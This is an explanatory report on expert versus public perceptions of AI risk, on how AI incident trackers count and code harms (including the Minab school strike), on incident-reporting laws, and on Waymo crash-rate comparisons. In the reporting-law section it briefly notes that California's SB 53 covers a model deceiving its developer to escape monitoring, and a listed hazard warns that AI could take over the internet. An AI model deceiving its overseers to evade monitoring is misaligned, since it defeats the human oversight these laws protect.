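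The nine qualities largely reduce to two factors, *dread risk* and *unknown risk*. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) revisited the research and found that dread had more influence than in the original study. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 people about 24 activities, including newer concerns such as fake news online. The two factors reappeared in the group averages, but individuals' answers fitted them only modestly, which is a reason not to use dread to explain why a particular person fears AI.

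AI seems likely to count as a dreaded and unknown risk. Yam pointed out to Wiblin that people chose to use the internet but may not even know when they are dealing with AI. In a 1999 Pew poll, when roughly 40 percent of Americans were online, 62 percent liked having access to so much information, and there was little of the worry that AI raises today. But concern about lack of control doesn't clearly distinguish the public from experts. In Pew's 2024 survey, slightly more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

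The original finding about experts is also less well supported than its fame suggests. It came from only 15 experts, and Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could be an expert on mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans at once. The instructions asked about the risk of dying, but lay participants may still have taken "risk" to include dread and unfairness. If so, the low correlation between their judgements and the death statistics wasn't a mistake. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed all nine studies that compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. Social and demographic differences between the groups made the later results hard to interpret.

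The theory is also difficult to apply to AI because there is no table of yearly deaths from AI like the ones experts could follow in the 1970s. AI researchers may believe they are judging the expected damage, but they first have to guess how large it is.

### Who gains, who pays and who agreed

A technology can benefit a country but harm some of the people in it. People can object to a risk for that reason without misjudging its size. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* reports that when Slovic and his colleagues extended their research to some 90 activities and technologies, respondents overwhelmingly saw the risks of nuclear power as involuntary and unfairly distributed. Cars killed far more people each year but raised few such concerns.

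If values of this kind matter for AI, people would be expected to accept it for some purposes and reject it for others, largely regardless of how much damage a mistake would do. Pew's figures fit this. Seventy percent of Americans were happy for AI to search for financial crimes, but 73 percent wanted it to have no role in advising people about faith in God, and 66 percent wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Yet a false accusation of fraud could easily do more measurable harm than a bad match. According to Yam, people are receptive to AI for work with large amounts of data but not for personal matters.

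The distribution of gains may also explain why Pew's experts were much more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. Both groups could be right, because respondents were judging their own prospects. Someone who presents papers at AI conferences will probably benefit, while a call-centre worker may not.

Experts also care about fairness. O'Donovan and colleagues found that a large majority of researchers worried that AI's risks and benefits would fall unequally. Among university researchers, 47 percent thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's text and images. In a British poll, 37 percent thought so, but a quarter of that sample said "don't know", compared with 5 percent of the researchers. Excluding those answers, the share is about half in both groups.

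### Earning a living from AI

Experts' careers, and often their money, depend on AI doing well. If that sways them, researchers at companies should be less worried about AI than those at universities, and in some respects they are. In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named the environment as their greatest worry. Pew found that experts at companies had more confidence in companies than experts at universities did.

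Self-interest doesn't explain all of the company researchers' views. They were more likely than other researchers to name jobs (9 percent against 7) or hype (7 percent against 4) as their greatest worry. Forty-three percent of them favoured requiring explicit permission to use training data, close to the university figure, although such a rule could cost their employers a lot of money. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build the technology. A financial interest seems to make people optimistic about what AI will bring them without making them deny its dangers. Optimism may also lead to the financial interest, since people who already like AI are more likely to take jobs in it.

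AI is also a bigger part of experts' daily lives than of most people's. Nearly 80 percent of the experts Pew surveyed thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27 percent of Americans said they did. The experts may be generalising from their own experience, or they may be counting AI that the public doesn't notice, such as software that sorts email.

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied missile guidance, argued that confidence in a technology is highest among people one step away from building it, who use or promote it. Those who build it know its flaws and are somewhat uncertain, while outsiders are the least confident. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident middle group forms a trough. For AI, this would mean that executives and enthusiastic users are more confident in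 the technology than the people who train the models.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the related idea that "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI, but their paper doesn't test this. They asked respondents how much their jobs involved AI, but they don't report comparing those who said "mostly" with those who said "slightly". They show that researchers disagree with one another, but researchers who disagree may each be sure of their own view. On training data, the researchers were much less likely than the public to answer "don't know".

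The theory may be too simple. Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed and observed climate modellers, found that the producers of a climate model were often hard to distinguish from its users. Modellers were also sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. Both points seem likely to apply to AI. An engineer who builds a medical chatbot on another company's language model is both a producer and a user, and a doctor may notice errors that the engineer can't.

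Male and female experts differ widely, and neither a career in AI nor knowledge of it explains why. In Pew's survey, female experts were closer to other women than to male experts in their views on whether AI would be good for the country. In the UCL survey, 8 percent of women and 4 percent of men named bias as their greatest worry. Women may be more alert to bias because they are more exposed to it, but they may also work in different parts of the field, in which case their jobs and knowledge would help explain the difference.

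Researchers' worries also vary with what they expect from AI. Fifty-one percent of respondents to UCL's survey agreed that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, is inevitable. About 5 percent of those who agreed named existential risk or control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to name hype. But those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI doesn't reliably make a researcher cautious.

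### Trust in the people in charge

Most people can't inspect an AI system themselves, so they may judge it by how much they trust the companies that build it and the governments that are supposed to supervise those companies. If so, people who trust these institutions less should see more risk. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists trust, familiarity and privacy among the main factors in studies of how people perceive AI's risks. But gender and political orientation complicate the results, and there is little systematic research on how these perceptions form.

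Distrust of companies may be one reason the public worries about AI, but it doesn't explain well why experts worry less. The experts Pew surveyed had almost as little confidence as the public that companies would develop AI responsibly, yet they were far more likely to think AI would be good for the country. Most of UCL's researchers also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities.

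Experts and the public differ much more in how far they trust AI itself. According to Wiblin, 51 percent of Pew's experts would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13 percent of the public. But asking whether people trust AI is very close to asking whether they think it works well, so this difference restates the gap more than it explains it. It is also unclear whether distrust leads people to see AI as dangerous or the reverse, because someone who has concluded that AI is dangerous has good reason to distrust the people who sell it.

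### What the surveys can separate

Comparing people within each group is more informative here than comparing experts with the public. Better-informed members of the public are no less worried than the rest, so ignorance can't be the main source of worry. Experts are optimistic even though they distrust companies almost as much as the public does, which rules out that distrust as the main reason the two groups differ.

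The remaining explanations are hard to separate. AI experts know more about AI than the public does, use it more and earn more from it, and most are men with advanced degrees. A survey comparing the two groups can't show which of these differences matters. It also can't easily distinguish the psychometric theory from an explanation based on values. Someone who resents being unable to avoid AI might dread a risk she can't control, or object that nobody asked for her consent, and she would give the same survey answer in either case.

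Other study designs could better test why experts and the public differ. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people once, but researchers could interview students before and after they take jobs in AI, to see whether the job changes their views or only attracts people who already held them. Anthropic polled staff from all departments, so researchers could compare its engineers with its accountants, who differ in technical knowledge but have the same employer. To separate the effects of control, fairness and trust, an experimenter could describe the same medical AI system to several random groups and change only whether patients may refuse it, who profits from it, or who supervises it.

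### Was expert judgement the better guide to nuclear power?

An explanation of why people disagree doesn't show who is right. *Rating the Risks* gives both lay and official estimates of deaths from nuclear power, an earlier case of such disagreement. When asked to imagine a disastrous year, almost 40 percent of lay respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident at about 2,000,000 to 1 in any one year, with 100 reactors running.

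The worst accident since then, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 people within months. Estimates of the eventual deaths from cancer range from thousands to tens of thousands. The official figure was a much better guide than the public's to deaths soon after an accident. But it left out deaths that come years later, so it was reasonable to dread nuclear power because of cancer.

The odds of a worst-case nuclear accident are harder to check. If the true chance of one in the United States were 1 in 1,000 a year, 2,000 times the official estimate, the chance of fifty years without one would still be about 95 percent (0.999⁵⁰). We therefore can't tell from fifty years without such an accident whether the experts were right or badly overconfident. Even for ordinary years, estimates of deaths from nuclear power rested on uncertain inferences about processes that scientists didn't fully understand,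 so experts whose ratings matched those estimates were agreeing with other experts rather than with a count of actual deaths.

Wright and colleagues argue that experts judge probabilities well when the task resembles their normal work and they get regular feedback on their mistakes. Weather forecasters have both, and their forecasts are excellent. Life insurance underwriters rarely find out whether a judgement was wrong, and when researchers asked them to estimate how often various events kill people, they overestimated much as students did. They did better than the students only at some comparisons between events. In Britain in the early 1990s, politicians selectively used expert predictions to reassure people about eating beef from herds with "mad cow disease", and the deaths that followed were poorly predicted.

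Repeated feedback is a reason to trust AI experts more on some harms than on others. Researchers who test chatbots can quickly find out how often the answers are wrong, although they need a different kind of evidence to learn how those answers affect people. Nobody gets repeated feedback on human extinction, so experts may have better arguments than the public on that question, but they have no record of accurate predictions.

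## How to count reported AI harms

Unlike weather forecasters, people who judge AI's harms have no reliable record of outcomes to learn from. The nearest substitute is a list of *AI incidents*, reported events in which an AI system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. In the summer of 2026, one well-known list had about 1,600 entries and another had about 17,600, but neither number is an estimate of how often AI harms people.

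### How an event becomes a data point

In June 2021, police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams, allegedly based on a facial-recognition match. About five years later, the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such cases, added the wrongful arrest as Incident 1476. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026.

In those five years, somebody had to notice the harm and connect it with AI. A journalist, a court or a company had to make it public, and an editor had to find the report and accept it. Then a person or a program had to code the report, or sort it by features such as type of harm and severity.

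Cases are lost at every step between a harm occurring and a database recording it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems cause 40,000 harms in a year. People notice 20,000 of them and realise that AI was involved in 8,000. Of these, 2,000 get into the news, and a database's editors find and accept 400, or one harm in a hundred. If newspapers cover twice as many of these cases, 4,000 get into the news and the editors record 800, though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

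Reported cases aren't typical of the rest. A suspect may never learn that facial recognition software identified him, and the victim of a sexual deepfake may not want anyone to find out, but a scam that uses a celebrity's cloned voice makes a good news story. Counts can also include cases wrongly attributed to AI. Many titles in Atherton's list have "purportedly" before "AI-generated" because a fake video may have been made with ordinary editing software.

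For each incident, the database's editors require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true.

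The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm, because incidents differ widely in severity and in how many people they affect. In Atherton's batch, a missile strike that killed at least 150 people at a school in Iran counts as one incident, as does Discord's moderation software wrongly banning more than 8,000 users. Two scams targeting Florida families who had lost their dogs count as two incidents.

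### Three trackers compared

The list with 17,600 entries is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label the events that involve AI. An *incident* is an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and a *hazard* is one in which AI could plausibly lead to harm.

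The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a third tracker, but it doesn't collect incidents of its own. It takes those in the AI Incident Database and has a language model classify them, as MIT AI Risk Initiative explains in *How is AI harming us?*

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets in | Specific events with alleged harm or near harm | Events with harm, and events that could plausibly lead to it | Incidents already in the AI Incident Database |
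| Source material | News, court filings, official notices, some social media posts | News articles only | The database's reports |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | The database's editors |
| Severity | No scale in the basic record; other groups add codes | Labels that a language model generates | Five levels in each of 13 categories of harm |
| Latest total | Numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | About 17,629 in mid-September 2026 | 1,600 |

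The OECD's total of 17,629 is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's, partly because many of its entries aren't harms. Of the 17 entries for 12 to 14 September at the top of the list in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, eight were hazards. One was an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI could take over the internet within a year. Two more were nearly identical entries about AI companies' announcement that weekend that they favoured slower development. Anyone who quotes the OECD total as a number of harms is therefore including warnings about what AI might do.

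The two sets of rules also differ on whether the same event counts as an incident. When researchers showed that AI tools could match voters in Georgia to their ballots, the OECD's software labelled this an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to leave out such demonstrations unless someone has exploited the flaw or nearly done so. The OECD also counted an Iowa plan to spend money from a settlement with Meta as an incident, while the AI Incident Database would normally attach a settlement to the original case.

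Even the OECD's total changes. Another snapshot, with a newer entry at the top, shows about 17,048, which is 581 fewer. This may be because the OECD is relabelling its older entries with the methods it adopted in November 2024.

The severity of an incident is harder to code than whether it happened. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) proposes three tiers of actual harm: incident, serious incident and disaster. *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. Tangible harm is easier to detect, so the data on it are more consistent. Coding by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 214 incidents had been coded under CSET's scheme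 by 2024.

MIT's language model is much faster. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes the model's agreement with a consensus of human experts as comparable to the agreement between two experts, which is reassuring only if experts usually agree. The tracker's lowest level, "negligible", also covers incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. A chart may therefore show many negligible scores for financial loss even if very few of those incidents involved a small loss.

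### Why a count can rise

Editors of the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AI may well have done more harm in 2025, but the count could also have risen because of wider AI use, more press attention, looser rules for what counts as an incident, or more work by the editors.

The OECD's monthly count of AI incidents seems to depend partly on how much the press writes about AI. The count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Journalists are writing more about AI in general, including its harms, so the count can rise without an increase in harm. The falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer either, because more articles about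 AI companies' share prices would also lower it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining attention relative to others, but a theme can get less coverage while the harm continues.

Editors' choices also affect the counts. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 109 between February and April 2026, by Atherton's count, to 148 in the next three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and those 15 account for more than a third of the increase. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press to find earlier ones. He rightly warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, but people who see only a chart of the totals will miss that warning.

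Selection affected the oldest entries as well. According to the AI Incident Database's history page, its founders filled gaps in the early collection by reading relevant links from the top three pages of Google results. Since then, the editors have worked from a growing set of rules. The October 2026 version clarifies that a coordinated campaign and a single event within it may each have an entry, so one editor may create two records where another might have created one.

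Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the database's figures for earlier years are continuously updated. In 2026, for example, the total for 2021 rose by one when the database added Williams's arrest. A recent year is therefore incomplete when people first compare it with older ones, which makes growth look slower than it was. Press attention and extra research make growth look faster, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

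### Harms that hardly ever appear

Job loss was the most common fear in every American state in Anthropic's survey, but only 5 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch fall under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, compared with 27 under scams and impersonation. This is weak evidence that people fear the wrong thing, because job loss is hard to record in a list of incidents. When a company stops hiring junior staff, for example, there is no event with a date and a victim to list.

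MIT's researchers acknowledge that their scale rates individual incidents, so it doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Environmental damage is hard to capture for the same reason, since data centres can raise electricity use across a region without any single accident. On an older page of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage.

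Biased screening is perhaps the clearest case of a real harm that the people it hurts cannot see. In another invented example, an employer's software invites 10 percent of qualified men to an interview and 8 percent of equally qualified women. Among 50,000 women, that is a thousand lost interviews. But the software rejects 92 percent of the women and fair software would still reject 90 percent, so no rejected woman can tell whether bias lost her the interview. Only someone with all the applications can find the bias. If a researcher finds it and publishes the percentages, the study counts as an "issue" rather than an incident under Atherton and McGregor's rules, unless it identifies particular cases. This rule is sensible for an archive of events, but it means the incident count may leave out all thousand lost interviews.

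Private harms pose a different problem, because the victims know about them but keep quiet. When New York authorities shut down 12 deepfake pornography websites in September 2026, about 1,200 victims became known at once, but the OECD's software recorded the case as a single entry.

### Estimating what two lists have missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake with a method called *capture-recapture*, which also works with lists of incidents. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

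Suppose that one list has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 60 appear on both. (These numbers are invented.) The longer list contains 60 of the other's 300 incidents, or 20 percent. If it also contains 20 percent of all incidents, the total is 400 divided by 0.2:

400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

Together the lists have 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 of the estimated 2,000 are missing from both. Accounting only for chance, the 95 percent range for the total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

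The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two lists built from the same news stories violate this assumption. In the earlier example, AI caused 40,000 harms, of which 2,000 were in the news. Two teams that each read a random part of the news could end up with lists of 400 and 300 incidents that share 60. Their estimate of 2,000 would be correct for harms in the news but twenty times too low for all harms, because the other 38,000 could not appear on either list.

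The estimate falls further if both teams notice the same famous stories. Say that 200 of the 2,000 stories are famous and each team finds half of them, independently. Of the other 1,800, one team finds 300 and the other 200. The lists still have 400 and 300 incidents, but they now share about 50 famous ones and 33.3 obscure ones:

400 × 300 / 83.3 = 1,440

Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If the researchers fail to recognise 20 of the original 60 shared incidents because the lists describe them differently, the estimated total rises from 2,000 to 3,000.

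Pairing the MIT tracker with the AI Incident Database would be useless. All of MIT's incidents come from the database, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missed incidents for the database. The OECD monitor is a better choice, but a researcher would first have to remove its hazards and merge its duplicates, and both lists would still depend heavily on the press. Hospital records, insurance claims or court rulings would make a more independent list. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor.

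### Coding the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American forces were using Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, which reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude.

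The OECD monitor has at least four entries for the strike. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) names Maven and reports more than 175 deaths. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from five days later, names Claude and reports 165 to 180. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), from April, names Maven again. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), from June, reports around 120 dead children. The deaths in the three entries that give a number add up to at least 460, about three times the UN figure.

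The OECD's method makes such duplicates likely because its software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles may end up as a separate event, and news about Minab continued for months.

The Claude entry from March has "death" as its type of harm but is labelled a "hazard", which means the harm hasn't happened. The reason seems to be that the OECD gives an event the most common label among its articles. Of the six articles under this entry, the software labelled three as hazards, two as background information and only one, about the deaths, as an incident. Most of the six were about Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

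AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* records the strike more neatly, as one incident with two news reports, and often uses the word "reportedly". But it also displays machine-assigned codes from an MIT scheme, which list "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk.

Officials' accounts to journalists don't fit those codes well. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. American databases had listed the site as a military facility for years, although walls separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users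 had expected the software to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. The military's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent, and none of their members reviewed the site.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This doesn't contradict the officials, because people can rely too much on software that works as intended. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added features that check the intelligence for inconsistencies. That shows such checks were possible, but not that anyone had promised them earlier.

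Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests that AI might have prevented the mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the false intelligence but can amplify existing failures. The speed of the campaign supports this view. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for checks.

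The editors asked whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The false record existed regardless of the AI, so a slower campaign might also have hit the school. But an officer with another hour might have looked at a recent photograph. Nobody outside the Pentagon can determine which would have happened, and people inside it may not be able to either.

A coder could still record three points in separate fields instead of choosing one "main cause". According to every account above, AI was part of the targeting process, but none traces the false label on the school to AI. Unnamed officials allege over-reliance on Maven, which belongs under MIT's heading for human-computer interaction rather than system failures. Separate fields would keep the strike in a count of incidents that involve AI without inflating a count of AI malfunctions. The coder should also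 mark the record as provisional, because the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

### What the reporting laws will reveal

Journalists can't report what companies keep to themselves, so legislators have begun to require companies to report. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing.

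| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
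| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Their developers; the law presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model, or from someone tampering with or stealing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Finally, it covers harm from an actual catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

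These reports could reveal events that journalists would otherwise not hear about, especially deception inside a laboratory. They will add almost no information about the harms that fill the existing databases, such as voice-cloning scams, wrongful arrests and sexual deepfakes, because these don't count as critical safety incidents, no matter how often they happen.

The European definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A biased hiring system could therefore qualify, which makes this the reporting duty most likely to uncover statistical harms. But the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never compares how its software treats men and women will have nothing to report. The rules for high-risk systems were originally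 due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

The Minab strike would probably fall outside all these duties. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A lawyer could argue that the strike was not lawful, because UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, but a developer would be very unlikely to raise that argument itself.

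California exempts companies' reports from its public-records law, so the public will see only the anonymised, aggregated summaries that the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish each year from 2027. Legally required reports would make a good second list for capture-recapture, because they don't depend on the press. But matching incidents across the two lists requires names, dates and places, so only officials with access to the full reports could do the calculation.

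## How to turn counts into rates

Even a complete list of AI incidents wouldn't show how dangerous any one AI system is, because people use some systems far more than others. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, counted the self-driving car crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a typical driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 89 crashes for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, and two rivals, Cruise and Zoox, had 50 and 10. These counts don't show whose cars were safest, because Waymo may have driven the most. Of the three, only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

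The *rate ratio* compares a system's harm rate with the same rate without AI:

rate ratio = (harmful events with AI / exposure with AI) / (harmful events without AI / exposure without AI)

A ratio of 1 means the two rates are the same, and a ratio of 0.25 means 75 percent less harm for the same amount of use. The calculation needs all four numbers, and both rates have to count the same kind of event among similar people or journeys. Researchers can come close to this for driverless cars. For chatbots and mental health, the public has even a rough figure for only one of the four, the number of users.

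### Redoing Waymo's calculation

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety page, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate ratio is

0.67 / 3.77 = 0.178

so Waymo's rate is about 82 percent lower. At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would have brought about 1,023 injury crashes (3.77 × 271.3). Waymo's cars had about 182 (0.67 × 271.3), which is 841 fewer.

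The 182 crashes include some that were other drivers' fault. Of the 182, 88 were rear-end crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 404. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind IIHS's count, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Most of the 88 rear-end crashes were therefore probably other drivers running into a Waymo.

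Anyone who repeats the calculation with official statistics has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and then hits somebody has the same record as either driver, yet it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

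### Which human drivers?

The human rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the 1,023 crashes that human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction falls from 82 to 73 percent.

Waymo's researchers also give more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars spend the most time. This is sensible because busy districts usually have more crashes per mile, but it makes the result depend on a model as well as on counts. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Both figures may be right, since they cover different years and different crashes, but the gap is wide enough that the 90 percent figure deserves some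 caution.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is the right benchmark for judging how a city's road safety changes when Waymos replace a typical mix of cars. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to leave her own car at home needs a stricter benchmark. Nobody can calculate it well, because police records show how many drunk drivers crashed, but no one knows how many miles people drove drunk or sober. Waymo gives a similar reason for not comparing its cars with taxis, which many of its passengers would probably have taken instead.

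Newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. They found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

### Crashes that nobody reports

About 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police, according to a federal estimate that Waymo uses, but self-driving companies have to report any crash in which somebody claims to have been hurt. Waymo therefore raises the human rate to account for the missing crashes. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's reduction is still large, at 74 percent instead of 82.

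Airbags provide another check, since they don't depend on anyone's account of an injury. Waymo had 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag went off, compared with 1.61 for human drivers, which is again 82 percent fewer. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported crashes in this comparison.

### Can a company mark its own work?

Waymo developed the method itself and published it in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Peer reviewers can judge a method, but they rarely audit a company's records. Still, it would be hard for Waymo to leave out a bad crash, because it has to report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it lets anyone download the data behind its results.

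Teoh and colleagues had no stake in the outcome and used a different method. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and kept the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06 per million miles.

For injury crashes alone, Auto Service World gives the IIHS team's rates as 0.28 and 1.49 per million miles, a reduction of 81 percent. Both rates are less than half of those on Waymo's page, partly because the IIHS team left out crashes in which, for example, somebody complained of pain and then walked away. The ratio between the rates, which is what matters for the comparison, is nearly the same. A rate of 0.28 over 50 million miles is only about 14 crashes, so the true reduction could be from roughly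 68 to 90 percent.

The IIHS researchers had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. But Waymo would have to be overstating its miles more than fivefold for its injury rate to be as high as human drivers', which seems very unlikely.

In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different objection. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. The cars had covered only about 50 million miles by the end of 2024, so more than 80 percent of the 271.3 million must come from the following eighteen months. The record is therefore fairly recent, but an eighteen-month average could still hide the effect of one bad update.

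### Too few miles to judge deaths

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the American death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would bring about three deaths:

271.3 × 1.10 / 100 = 2.98

If Waymo's cars were as deadly as the national average, they would have about a 5 percent chance (e^−2.98) of driving that far without a death. Having no deaths would therefore be only modest evidence that they are less deadly, and having two or three would be almost no evidence either way. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so the right benchmark for city streets may be different.

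Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to report deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. By its figures, its cars had about 3 crashes with a death or serious injury, while human drivers would have had 58. This is encouraging, but a car could be very good at avoiding serious injuries in general and still have a rare flaw that kills people.

### Failures that injure no one

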